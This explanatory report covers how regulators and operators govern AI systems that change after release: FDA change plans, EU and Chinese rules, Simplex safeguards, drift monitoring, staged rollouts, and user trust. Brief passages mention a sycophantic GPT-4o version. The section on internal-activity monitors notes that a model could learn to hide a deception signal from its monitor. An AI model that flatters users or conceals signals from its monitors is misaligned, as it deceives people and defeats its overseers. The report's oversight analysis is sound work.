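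The FAA treats learning in use as a research topic. A system that learns in flight might pick up something anomalous or something that does not apply elsewhere, and so become less safe than the version the agency accepted. The FAA thinks such systems may need new regulations, such as requirements for active monitoring or repeated certification.

EASA's proposed rules from November 2025 would likewise bar safety-related systems from learning while in use, but they are not final. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the public comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet published its responses when it held a conference in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to specific areas of aviation.

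EASA's June 2026 draft guidance also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Engineers can train such a system in a simulator and freeze it before installation, so the guidance does not necessarily permit learning in flight. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) tells them to ask how an operator will detect drift and declining performance after deployment, but the paper does not mention learning in use.

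### China: a locked algorithm

China's medical regulator, the National Medical Products Administration, does not allow devices to learn in use. Liu and Yu (2026) explain in *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* that the algorithm must be locked so that identical inputs produce the same results. A manufacturer can still develop a self-learning algorithm. However, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *A decade of review in global regulation and research* that the manufacturer must define how the algorithm learns and prevent automatic updates after the device goes on sale, unless the regulator approves a modification.

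The regulator normally requires a manufacturer to resubmit the device for review if it changes the algorithm itself. If the manufacturer only adds training data, it must resubmit the device when performance differs from the last registered version's by a statistically significant amount. Otherwise it can manage the update under its own quality system.

Comparing with the last registered version prevents small, unreviewed losses from adding up unnoticed. But statistical significance depends on the size of the test as well as the size of the change. Suppose a manufacturer tests the old and new versions on 200 separate cases each, and accuracy falls from 90 to 85 per cent. That fall would not be significant on a standard test. With 20,000 cases each, an improvement from 90 to 90.7 per cent would be. Applied by itself, the rule would send the slight improvement to the regulator and leave the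 possible five-point loss with the manufacturer. A minimum sample size, or a limit on how large a loss the test could have missed, would reduce this problem.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone furthest in approving changes in advance. A December 2022 law allows it to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application, provided it follows the plan. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan have three parts. The 2024 version recommends the same parts and explains them at length.

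In the first part, the description of modifications, the manufacturer lists a limited number of specific changes that it can test and gives the reason for each. These might include retraining the model on new data of the same kind, accepting images from another make of scanner, or extending the device to a group of patients for whom the manufacturer previously had too little data. The plan cannot include a change to the device's intended use.

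The second part, the modification protocol, covers how the manufacturer will carry out each change. It has to address four matters:

- how it will collect and label new data, and keep the test cases away from the people and programs that train the model;
- what will trigger retraining, such as a certain quantity of new data or signs of drift, and which parts of the model may change;
- how it will test the result, with pass marks set in advance;
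- how it will install the update, tell users about it and monitor the device afterwards.

The FDA asks manufacturers to compare a new version with both the original device and the latest version, which also prevents small losses from adding up unnoticed. If a change fails its tests and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out.

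The third part is the impact assessment. The manufacturer describes the benefits and risks of each change, explains how the tests will control those risks, and considers how the changes interact and their combined effect. Two changes that are safe separately may not be safe together. For example, a medication alert system might start to accept records from a second hospital and also learn to interrupt doctors less often. If the second hospital's records often omit warfarin, the combined system could fail to alert doctors about the patients whose records are least complete.

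FDA staff stressed in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), that plans are optional. If a manufacturer with a plan wants to make a significant change that the plan does not cover, or to skip the agreed tests, it will probably need a new authorisation first. Selling the changed device without one can lead to seizure or a court order. Changes to the plan itself will generally need FDA review too.

### Automatic and local updates

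Unlike China's regulator, the FDA does not rule out learning in use. Manufacturers must state whether people or software will carry out each change. The agency will consider plans for automatic changes but does not promise to approve them. It warns that such plans are more complex, suggests that manufacturers set "boundaries or guardrails" for automatic updates, and recommends discussing the plans with the agency before applying.

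A plan must also specify whether all copies of a device will change in the same way. If copies will adapt to individual hospitals or patients, the manufacturer must say which local conditions justify the adaptation, and the information supplied to users should describe the version they have.

Local adaptation can make a device fit its patients better, but it leaves less evidence about each version. Suppose 100 hospitals use the same version and each supplies 50 test cases, all without a failure. At 95 per cent confidence, the 5,000 cases rule out an average failure rate above about 0.06 per cent. If every hospital has its own version, the 50 cases for each version rule out only failure rates above about 6 per cent. A manufacturer could reduce this problem by adapting one small part, such as the threshold for an alert, and keeping the rest the same everywhere.

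### Fibresolve, before and after

Fibresolve is a program that reads chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. When the scan is unclear, patients may otherwise need a surgical biopsy, which carries some risk of death. The FDA authorised the program in 2024 together with a change plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the manufacturer, IMVARIA, describe the first update in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*.

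Version 1 uses only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). It then combines the two models' results. If any of these three values is missing, the program uses version 1.

The plan required version 2 to meet the same targets as the original device. Its sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom it flags) had to be above 30 per cent, and its specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag) above 80 per cent. The manufacturer also had to show that neither figure had fallen by more than 10 percentage points. It ran both versions on the same 300 patients from two US centres, 83 of whom had the disease.

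| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in percentage points (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0 per cent (34 of 83) | 44.6 per cent (37 of 83) | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6 per cent (188 of 217) | 88.0 per cent (191 of 217) | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed because both intervals lie well above −10. Both also include zero, so the results do not show that it is better. The versions disagreed on ten patients, and version 2 was right about six more patients overall, so it must have corrected eight errors and made two new ones. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11 per cent of the time.

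Among the 137 patients with thin-slice scans, the kind Fibresolve is designed for, specificity rose from 82.5 to 84.5 per cent. The interval for version 2 is 76.0 to 90.4 per cent, so its true specificity could be below 80 per cent. Both versions detected only 11.8 per cent of cases among patients whose lungs still worked fairly well, which suggests that the extra information did not help with early disease.

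The manufacturer had already used the same 300 patients to test version 1. Neither version was trained on them, and testing both on the same patients makes the comparison precise. But their records date from 2005 to 2018, so the test could not show whether either version does worse on today's patients. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers how they will add newer data so that results reflect current patients and care. Results on these 300 patients will also become weaker evidence if the manufacturer keeps using them to choose later versions.

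As the FDA intended, the plan allowed one specific change, required a direct comparison and kept the old version as a fallback. But the 10-point margin is generous. Among 83 patients with the disease, a loss of 10 points would mean about eight more missed diagnoses.

### The EU's rules on substantial modification

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the legal requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose.

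The EU AI Act explicitly provides for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation don't count as substantial modifications. Article 15 also requires providers to reduce the risk of biased feedback loops. EU law therefore permits such learning in principle, though rules for particular products may be stricter.

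Khan and Saeed (2026) point out in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* that the Act does not specify how detailed the description of future changes must be. The Act's term "substantial modification" also has no direct equivalent in medical-device law, so manufacturers may have to judge the same update by two tests. Until official standards exist, Khan and Saeed would require a new assessment whenever retraining alters clinically relevant performance recorded in the documentation. This is their interpretation, and it is strict because it could require a new assessment even when performance improves.

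Khan and Saeed consider a chatbot that decides how urgently patients need care and runs on another company's language model. When that company retrains its model, the chatbot begins to rank patients differently, although the firm selling it has changed nothing. Khan and Saeed recommend that the firm test the chatbot again, inform its assessors and go back to the last validated version in the meantime. The firm can go back only if the model's supplier still offers the old version, so its contract should guarantee access to that version and notice of changes. The returns assistant's operator could ask its own provider for the same terms.

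These duties do not apply yet. An amendment adopted in July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month. Freyer and colleagues give August 2028 as the date for medical devices. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must decide where to limit the Act's requirements because device law already gives equivalent protection.

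In December 2025, the Commission proposed a separate reform of medical-device law that would add predetermined change control plans. The European Parliament was still considering amendments in late August 2026. Under the present rules, an update may count as a significant change and require a new conformity assessment. Freyer and colleagues, one of whom works for the device maker Philips, write that the cost often leads manufacturers to sell devices with static models.

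### Changes that nobody foresaw

A manufacturer can include a change in a plan only if it can describe the change in its application. Freyer and colleagues argue that this is often impossible for innovative devices, and that plans therefore do not accommodate open-ended adaptation. They mention diagnostic models that learn continuously and agents that consult databases other people keep updating. With such agents, the manufacturer may have changed nothing, so it is unclear what it would list as a modification.

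The restriction also makes advance approval possible. Assessors can judge "retrain on more scans of the same kind" because they can say what a good result would look like, which they cannot do for "learn whatever proves useful". A plan can allow for some surprises by naming a trigger without naming its cause. A manufacturer in 2019 would not have listed a pandemic, but it could have written "if alerts per patient double within a month, suspend the alerts and recalibrate the model on recent cases".

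A more serious weakness of advance approval is that a change covered by the plan can still fail in unforeseen ways. For example, a plan that relied on OpenAI's stored tests would have allowed the release of the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Advance approval therefore works best when the plan also includes a limited first release and a quick way to restore the previous version.

The plans may also still not be widely used. Khan and Saeed cite a study of machine-learning devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, which found that few had such a plan.

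### Choosing

Where the law leaves a choice, how much change to allow after release depends mainly on how much harm a wrong output could do, whether anyone could undo it, and how quickly the system's surroundings change. If the harm is reversible, the operator can release a version, monitor it and withdraw it if necessary; otherwise, nearly all the evidence has to come before release. The surroundings count as changing quickly if the system would become noticeably worse before assessors could finish checking a replacement.

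Human review of the output makes an error reversible only if the reviewer would usually notice the error in time. People often treat review alone as enough, but a doctor who dismisses forty alerts a day may not notice an error in time.

When errors are serious and irreversible and drift is fast, all four choices may be inadequate, because a frozen system becomes outdated and a changing one changes faster than the operator can test it. The operator may then have to limit the system to a smaller role, such as flagging cases that people would examine anyway.

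| Harm from an error | Can anyone undo it? | Drift | Suggested choice | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Yes | Slow | Freeze, and retrain when convenient | Sorting holiday photographs |
| Slight | Yes | Fast | Learning in use, within fixed limits | Filtering spam |
| Slight | No | Slow | Assess each new version | Writing product descriptions for a printed catalogue |
| Slight | No | Fast | Approve a class of changes in advance | Choosing which customers receive a promotional text message |
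| Serious | Yes | Slow | Assess each new version | Recommending decisions on insurance claims, with a prompt appeal |
| Serious | Yes | Fast | Approve a class of changes in advance, with a quick way back | Blocking bank cards on suspicion of fraud |
| Serious | No | Slow | Freeze, and assess any replacement as thoroughly as the original | Finding the runway during a landing |
| Serious | No | Fast | Advance approval only if testing can keep pace; otherwise people or simple fixed rules decide | Warning of sepsis during a new epidemic |

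## Monitoring and limiting a system that changes in use

Simple fixed rules can also monitor an adaptive system and take over only when it comes close to causing harm. The operator then needs strong evidence about the rules and the action they trigger, but can accept weaker evidence about each new version of the system. Where no such rules are possible, the operator has to watch for signs of trouble and be ready to withdraw a bad version quickly.

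### A simple controller in reserve

Control engineers call the best-known arrangement of this kind Simplex. It pairs a capable controller that nobody has verified, such as a neural network that is still learning, with a simple backup that engineers have verified. As Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to upgrade controllers while the systems were running. It works in a repeating cycle:

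1. Sensors measure the state of the system, such as a vehicle's speed and its distance from the nearest obstacle.
2. The learning controller proposes an action.
3. A fixed rule works out whether the backup could still prevent harm if it took over at the next check instead of now.
4. If it could, the proposed action goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately.
5. The learning controller gets control back once the system is well clear of danger or a person has approved the return.

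The main controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who fainted in a tight turn over Arizona in May 2016. His F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A collision-avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

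A well-designed safeguard's guarantee does not depend on the main controller, so, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers need not verify the safeguard again when the main controller changes. This makes Simplex attractive for adaptive systems. A network that alters itself after every action has no meaningful test record, but the evidence about the backup and the switching rule remains valid.

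Nesti and colleagues built two working examples. In one, a small neural network balanced a pendulum upright. Every two milliseconds, a monitor calculated an index that was 0 when the pendulum was perfectly balanced and 1 at the limit from which the backup controller could reliably recover it. The backup took over at 1 and kept control until the index fell below 0.1, which prevented rapid switching between the two controllers.

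The other example was a rover that steered itself along a corridor. As it approached an obstacle, the safeguard limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second and then to 1, before stopping it until a person cleared it to continue. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the safeguard triggered a stop within a tenth of a second. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover swerved more than usual, but the speed limits took effect and it finished the course without a collision.

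### When to switch

The switching rule must hand control to the backup while the backup can still prevent a failure. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls the states from which the backup can succeed "recoverable", and describes a common rule that adds a margin for how far the system can move before the next check.

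For example, a vehicle that travels at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s² needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop (the square of its speed divided by twice its braking rate). If the rule checks the distance to an obstacle every 0.2 seconds, the vehicle covers 2 metres between checks, so the rule must switch at 12 metres. At 12.1 metres it can wait, because the vehicle will still be 10.1 metres away at the next check. If it waited at 11.9 metres, the vehicle would be 9.9 metres away at the next check, too close to stop in time.

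This calculation assumes that the vehicle cannot speed up between checks. If the learning controller could accelerate at 3 m/s², the vehicle might cover 2.06 metres by the next check and then need another 11.24 metres to stop, so the rule would have to switch at 13.3 metres. A wet road has a larger effect. If it limits braking to 2.5 m/s², the vehicle needs 20 metres to stop, and the switching distance rises to 22 metres. Under a rule written for dry roads, the vehicle would hit the obstacle at 6.3 metres per second or more, even though the rule and the brakes had worked as designed.

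A rule set for the worst road would make the vehicle brake needlessly on all the others. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, observe that the main controller's freedom depends on how precisely engineers know what the backup can handle. Their system works out these limits during operation for the current conditions, and chooses among several backups. It stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

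Needless interventions can also lead operators to turn a safeguard off. One F-16 pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch off the collision-avoidance system. The system's designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". They had test pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to, then used the results to set the system to act later than an alert pilot would.

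The backup and the rule also have to keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so if an operating system crash stopped the backup, the machine would be unprotected. Nesti and colleagues reduced this risk by running the network and the safeguard in two isolated parts of the same computer.

### A measurable danger and a safe fallback

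Simplex works only if a sensor can measure the danger before harm occurs and the fallback action is safe whenever the rule triggers it. A vehicle approaching a wall meets both conditions, since distance is easy to measure and a stationary vehicle is usually safe. An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, but it can circle at a safe height.

Measuring the danger is harder if the measurement comes from a neural network. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe a case in which the perception software omits a pedestrian from its description of the scene. A correct switching rule can then miss the danger because its input doesn't include the pedestrian. Nesti and colleagues avoided this problem by having the rover's safeguard use distances from a laser scanner, while the network used the camera. *Synergistic Simplex*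 (2026) applies a verifiable backup to perception itself.

A conversation usually has neither a measurable danger nor a safe fallback. No instrument measures how close a customer is to being misled. The operator could have a second language model rate each answer, but would then need evidence about that model too. A rule such as "hand over to a person if the model's confidence is below 80 per cent" may work well in tests, but Zheng and colleagues stress that a threshold found by testing is not a formal guarantee. Handing over is also safe only if a person is available to answer.

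Diagnosis is even harder to monitor, because a missed tumour may not be discovered until a year later and the monitor cannot detect the error before then. Withholding a diagnosis is not a safe fallback, since a patient with sepsis can die while waiting for one. Treating everyone would harm some of the healthy patients. The hospital can ask a doctor to make the diagnosis instead, but that takes time and the doctor can also be wrong.

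Operators can often solve part of the problem by limiting what the system's output can do. Zheng and colleagues separate a model's capability from its authority, so that the model may propose anything but fixed rules control what takes effect. The refund program already does this for the returns assistant. The operator could add a rule that holds all further refunds for review once the day's total passes £2,000. That would limit the cost of a bad update, though an honest customer with a broken kettle might still get the wrong answer.

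Even in vehicles, most such safeguards do not check whether the vehicle can still complete its journey and deal instead with local dangers such as collisions, according to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026).

### Unfamiliar inputs

When nobody can measure the danger directly, a monitor can at least flag inputs for which there is little evidence that the system works. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish three situations, using a European car that reads traffic signs:

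- A Chinese sign is outside the car's operational design domain.
- A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training data contained too few examples of it.
- Another European sign appeared often enough in the data, but the network failed to learn it.

A simple monitor converts each input into a list of numbers and measures how far that list is from those of the nearest training examples. It might flag the Chinese sign and perhaps the rare European one. It would probably miss the sign that the network failed to learn, because that sign resembles the training examples.

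Most flags may be false alarms. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 messages to the returns assistant are of an unfamiliar kind, and that the monitor flags nine of them along with 1 per cent of the ordinary ones. Only about 8 per cent of the roughly 109 flagged messages would then be unfamiliar. Staff could easily check 109 messages, but they might stop looking closely after the first fifty ordinary ones.

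If the system learns, the operator also has to decide which inputs the monitor should treat as familiar. A monitor that compares inputs with the original training data will keep flagging products that the assistant has since learned about. A monitor that adds every new message to its reference data will gradually accept anything, including a slow attack. A sensible compromise is to update the reference data only when the operator approves a new version.

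### Drift without labels

Drift shows up across many inputs taken together, even when no single input looks unusual. Hodge and colleagues list causes such as a camera that has begun to blur, more fog than the designers expected, and a program that reports temperatures in Celsius to one that expects Fahrenheit.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a common way to detect such changes. For each value, it compares the share of the old data below that value with the share of the new data below it, and takes the largest difference. If 60 per cent of last year's messages had fewer than 50 words and only 35 per cent of this month's do, the difference at that length is 25 percentage points. With enough messages, a difference that large would hardly ever occur by chance.

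*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, explains that operators often use drift as a substitute for the error rate because they do not know the right answers while the system is in use. Drift is an imperfect substitute. Before Christmas, the returns assistant might receive far more messages about toys and still label them all correctly. If a new law changed the meaning of "faulty", the messages would look the same as before, but many of the labels would be wrong, and somebody would have to check them to find that out.

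### How long a rise in errors can last

Checking answers takes time, and a system can do a lot of harm while the evidence accumulates. Suppose that a system makes 1,000 decisions a day and that its error rate rises from 2 to 4 per cent. Experts check ten randomly chosen decisions a day. The operator wants at most a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and at least an 80 per cent chance of noticing the rise. A standard formula gives the number of checked cases needed:

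*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.04 × 0.96)) / (0.04 − 0.02)]² ≈ 390.

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and the 80 per cent chance of detecting the new error rate. In 390 cases, the experts would find about 8 errors at the old rate and about 16 at the new rate. The operator would raise the alarm at 13 errors.

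At ten cases a day, this takes 39 days, during which the system makes 39,000 decisions and the extra 2 per cent amounts to 780 errors. Even then, the operator has a one in five chance of missing the rise and having to continue testing. If the error rate never changed, repeating the test throughout the year would also give roughly a 37 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

The number of extra errors depends on the share of decisions that experts check. If they checked 50 a day, the operator would have enough cases to detect the rise after eight days, by which time the system would have made about 156 extra errors. A larger rise is quicker to detect but can still do considerable harm. Detecting a rise from 2 to 10 per cent takes roughly 40 cases, or four days at 10 checks a day, during which the system makes about 320 extra errors.

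All these figures assume that experts know the right answer the same day. If the right answer is known only after three months, as may happen with an insurance claim, the delay grows by three months. The figures also assume that the error rate stays at its new level. If the system changes every week, each version has only 70 checked cases, and a bad version may be replaced before anyone has enough evidence to identify it.

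### Reading a model's internal activity

A monitor can also use a neural network's internal activity while the network produces an answer. Nesti and colleagues mention this option for Simplex but did not test it. In a common method, engineers record this activity on examples with and without some feature, such as an attempt to deceive. They fit a simple formula that separates the two groups and apply it to every new answer. Such a monitor needs no expert to label each new case, and it can raise an alarm before anyone receives the answer. For example, it might detect that the returns assistant internally represents a customer's story as false even though its reply accepts the story.

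This method is weaker in adaptive systems because engineers fit the formula to one version of the network, and retraining can change how the network represents the same feature. Engineers therefore have to test the monitor again after each update. They should also avoid training the model to lower the monitor's score, because the model could learn to hide the signal without changing its behavior.

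Retraining can break such a monitor without anyone noticing, so an operator should not depend on it alone. The operator can reasonably use it to help choose which answers people should check, while fixed rules continue to limit what the system can do.

### Releasing an update in stages

Since errors can continue for weeks before an operator notices them, it makes sense to give a new version little influence at first.

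The operator starts with regression tests, which compare the old and new versions on stored cases. These cases should cover old skills and every serious past failure. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) describes release software that automatically blocks an update if it misses its safety thresholds or lacks a verifiable record of where it came from.

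The new version then runs alongside the old one on live cases, but customers see only the old version's answers. At 500 conversations a day, the operator can compare the two versions on 3,000 current messages in six days, and staff need to examine only the messages where the versions disagree. But the operator cannot learn from this trial how customers would respond to the new version's answers. If the new version also learns from the conversations during the trial, it learns from customers' replies to the old version's answers.

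A limited release can show how people respond to a new version. Suppose the operator gives it to a random 5 per cent of customers, who account for 25 conversations a day, and staff check every one. If the new version's error rate is 4 per cent and the old version's was 2 per cent, staff will have the 390 cases they need after 16 days, and the release will have caused about eight extra errors. If every customer had received the new version and staff had still checked 25 conversations a day, it would have caused about 156 extra errors.

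The customers should be a random sample, because volunteers may like what other customers would not. A small release is also a poor way to find rare failures. If the new version does something terrible once in 1,000 conversations, the operator will wait 40 days on average to see it.

Rollback means returning to the earlier version. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to do this with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Rollback is harder with a system that stores what it learns. If a bad version of the returns assistant has written "customer often lies about faults" into 200 customers' notes, restoring the old model leaves those notes in place for it to read. The operator needs dated copies of the memory and a record of which version wrote each note. Even then, some effects, such as refunds already paid, will remain.

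Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) propose in *AEGIS* that earlier approved versions keep running in the background after an update is released, so that their answers can be compared with the current version's. A sudden increase in disagreement about one group of patients could be a sign of poisoned data, even if average accuracy had not changed. The researchers have not yet tested this.

### Keeping the assurance argument up to date

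Engineers in safety-critical industries use a safety case, a structured argument with evidence for each claim, to justify relying on a system. Hodge and colleagues say that the operator must maintain the safety case throughout the system's life, and that monitoring should record anything that would invalidate it.

One claim about the returns assistant might be that it mislabels fewer than one message in 1,000. This claim depends on a test of the current version, on messages staying similar to those in the test, and on the law keeping its definition of "faulty". The operator can have the release software withdraw the test result whenever the version changes, a drift monitor compare new messages with those in the test, and a lawyer watch for new legislation. If any of the three no longer holds, the operator limits what the assistant may do until someone replaces the missing evidence.

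Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of how developers put responsible AI principles into practice. They found many tools that detect drift, keep records or enforce rules, but few that link what a monitor detects to the people responsible and to the evidence for compliance. Many of the studies described only a design or a prototype, so there is little evidence of how well such tools work over years of ordinary use.

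### AEGIS: from monitoring results to decisions

AEGIS is an attempt to make that link for medical AI. Afdideh and colleagues designed it to help manufacturers carry out predetermined change control plans and meet European requirements for monitoring devices on the market. Each time the manufacturer retrains a model, AEGIS separately assesses whether the new model may replace the old one and whether the model now in use is still safe.

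It answers the first with one of four decisions, which it considers in this order:

1. Reject the new model if it falls below a safety limit.
2. Send it for clinical review if it is close to that limit or clearly worse than a fixed reference.
3. Approve it on condition of closer monitoring if the new data show minor drift.
4. Approve it if it passes every check.

AEGIS tests the model in use on the latest data and raises an alarm if the model performs too badly or the data have changed drastically. An alarm can occur whether AEGIS approves or rejects the replacement model. "Approve" with an alarm means that the model in use has a problem and the replacement is ready. "Reject" with an alarm is the worst result, because the model in use may be unsafe and the new one cannot replace it.

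The researchers tried AEGIS on a model that identifies sepsis from hospital records. They tested every new version on the same 4,067 patients, whose records they never used for training. They set the safety limit at a sensitivity of 65 per cent and used the first version's 72.3 per cent as the reference. The drift score was the share of 34 measurements whose distribution had changed significantly.

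| Round | New data | Drift score | Sensitivity of the new model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Patients from the same hospital | 0 | 72.3–75.3 per cent | Approve |
| 6 | Patients from a second hospital | 0.41 | 80.9 per cent | Approve with closer monitoring |
| 7 | A clean batch, after the second hospital's data had contaminated the training set | 0 | 70.2 per cent | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 patients with grossly distorted measurements | 1.00 | 69.7 per cent | Approve, with an alarm |
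| 9 | A clean batch | 0.03 | 82.4 per cent | Approve |
| 10 | 25,000 records with corrupted measurements and labels | 1.00 | 42.8 per cent | Reject, with an alarm |

The model in round 7 went to clinical review because its sensitivity was 2.1 percentage points below the reference, more than the permitted 1.5. The model in round 8 was slightly worse, but AEGIS approved it because the full system defers the comparison with the reference when the alarm is raised. Afdideh and colleagues report that a simpler configuration without the alarm would have sent this model for review as well. Deferring the comparison is defensible if the model in use is failing badly, but it relaxes a check when something is plainly wrong with the data.

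The software also kept every batch for training, whether it accepted or rejected the model. By round 10, corrupted records made up just over half of the training data. Rejecting the model protected patients, but a hospital would have to remove those records before it could train a better model.

Afdideh and colleagues designed rounds 6 to 10 to produce particular decisions, so the results show that the decision rules work as intended. To see whether AEGIS could detect a real change, they compared batches of patients from the two hospitals. In batches of 100, the drift score was always higher for the second hospital than for the first, but it never reached the threshold of 0.30. It reached the threshold in 11 per cent of batches of 200 and in all batches of 500. There were no false alarms. A hospital with ten suitable patients a day would therefore have to wait 50 days for a reliable warning,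 or set a lower threshold and test how many false alarms it caused.

A second trial used a model that outlines brain tumours on scans. Each model was scored on how well its outlines overlapped with an expert's, with 1 for a perfect match. For this trial, the researchers required each new model to do at least as well as the last approved one on a fixed set of patients. AEGIS approved the round 7 model, which scored 0.742. It rejected the next five, which scored between 0.698 and 0.723, although all were above the safety limit of 0.676.

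If this strict rule had instead allowed a loss of 0.019 per round, AEGIS would have approved all five models one after another, because each approval would have lowered the standard for the next. The score would have fallen by 0.044 in total. But while results on the fixed test set were getting worse, results on newly arriving patients mostly improved, from 0.892 in round 7 to 0.931 in round 11. A fixed test set protects against gradual losses, but it can also block a useful adaptation if it no longer resembles the hospital's current patients. Someone who knows those patients has to decide whether a falling score reflects a real loss or an outdated test set.

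AEGIS detects changes in the input data but does not directly detect changes in the relation between those data and the right answer. The trials also used existing records. In the sepsis trial, the model used data from each patient's whole stay in intensive care, whereas a real warning system would have only the data available in the first hours.

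## Helping people rely on a changing system to the right degree

When a hospital approves a new sepsis model, its doctors have already learned from the old one which warnings to act on at once and which to check, and they will probably carry on in the same way. Whether the update helps patients therefore depends partly on how quickly doctors adjust those habits to the new model.

### How people come to rely on a machine

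The usual account of how trust forms comes from research on couples. In 1985, the psychologists John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna proposed that trust in a partner grows in three stages. The first is predictability, when one person has seen the other behave consistently. The second is dependability, when they conclude that their partner is a reliable person. The third is faith, when they believe this will hold in situations the couple have never faced. Lee and See mention a study of workers adapting to new technology who went through similar stages: trial and error, then an understanding of how the technology worked, then faith.

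In 1994, Bonnie Muir applied the three stages of trust between people (predictability, then dependability, then faith) to machines. She and Neville Moray then tested the idea on a simulated milk pasteurisation plant, where operators could run a pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. They expected trust to grow in the same order, but *Revisiting Trust in Machines* notes that their results suggested the reverse. In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, Jieun Lee (2020) repeated the experiment with 12 male students and again with engineering students, and ran a related one on partly automated cars in a driving simulator. Dependability was generally the best predictor of trust throughout. These samples are too small to settle the order, but people seem to decide early on what sort of machine they are dealing with.

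A change to the system undermines the second step, from consistent behaviour to dependability. What the doctors observed is still true of the old version, but it supports a prediction only if whatever produced those answers is still in place. The third step is the weak point for a fixed system, because the system may handle an unfamiliar case badly. Once an adaptive system changes, its handling of familiar cases is also in doubt, and users may see no difference on the screen. If people do begin with faith, they may also trust a new version because of its predecessor's reputation, before anyone has watched it work.

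Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. They use "temporal specificity" to describe how closely trust follows moment-to-moment changes in that ability. Adaptive systems require high temporal specificity, but in some of the studies Lee and See review, some people's trust changed substantially with the automation's capability while other people's hardly changed. Choosing wary users may not help, since in one experiment people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, while the others detected only 18.7 per cent.

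Trust lets people check a system less often, but less checking lets more errors through. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, define trust as reduced checking and study it with game theory. One type of user in their model checks every time until she has seen a set number of good results, then checks only occasionally. Suppose she wants ten good results and then checks one use in ten. Over 100 uses, she makes about 19 checks instead of 100. If the system then gets worse, she will miss an average of nine errors before she catches the first. That average doesn't depend on how common errors are, because she catches one in ten of them.

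She could start counting again after every update. With an update every 20 uses, she would check about 11 of them, and with an update every ten uses she would never stop checking. Bashir and colleagues' model does not cover such updates, because each developer in it supplies a user with either safe or unsafe technology throughout. Still, safe and widely used AI emerged in their model when the penalty for unsafe technology exceeded the extra cost of safety and it remained practical for users to check now and then. Frequent unannounced changes make checking more burdensome.

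### When a better model makes a worse team

An update that makes some previously right answers wrong can hurt an experienced user even if it raises average accuracy. In 2019, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested this in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* with a game in which people inspected products on a simulated assembly line. Software recommended an answer for each product, and players could accept it or work out their own. The software's mistakes followed a pattern, so players could learn when to ignore its recommendations.

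Partway through the 150-round game, the researchers replaced the software, which was right 80 per cent of the time, with a version that was right 85 per cent of the time. For some players, the new version made mistakes only where the old one had, while for others it made mistakes where the old one had been right. The first group did better after the update and the second did worse, although the software had improved by the same amount for both groups.

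The damage can be large when mistakes are costly. Suppose a player earns 4 cents for accepting a right answer, loses 16 cents for accepting a wrong one and gets nothing for working out the answer herself. The old version errs on 20 products in 100, all of a kind she recognises. She works those out herself, accepts the other 80 answers and earns $3.20. The new version errs on only 15, but all of them are among the 80 she accepts, so she earns 20 cents per 100 products until she notices.

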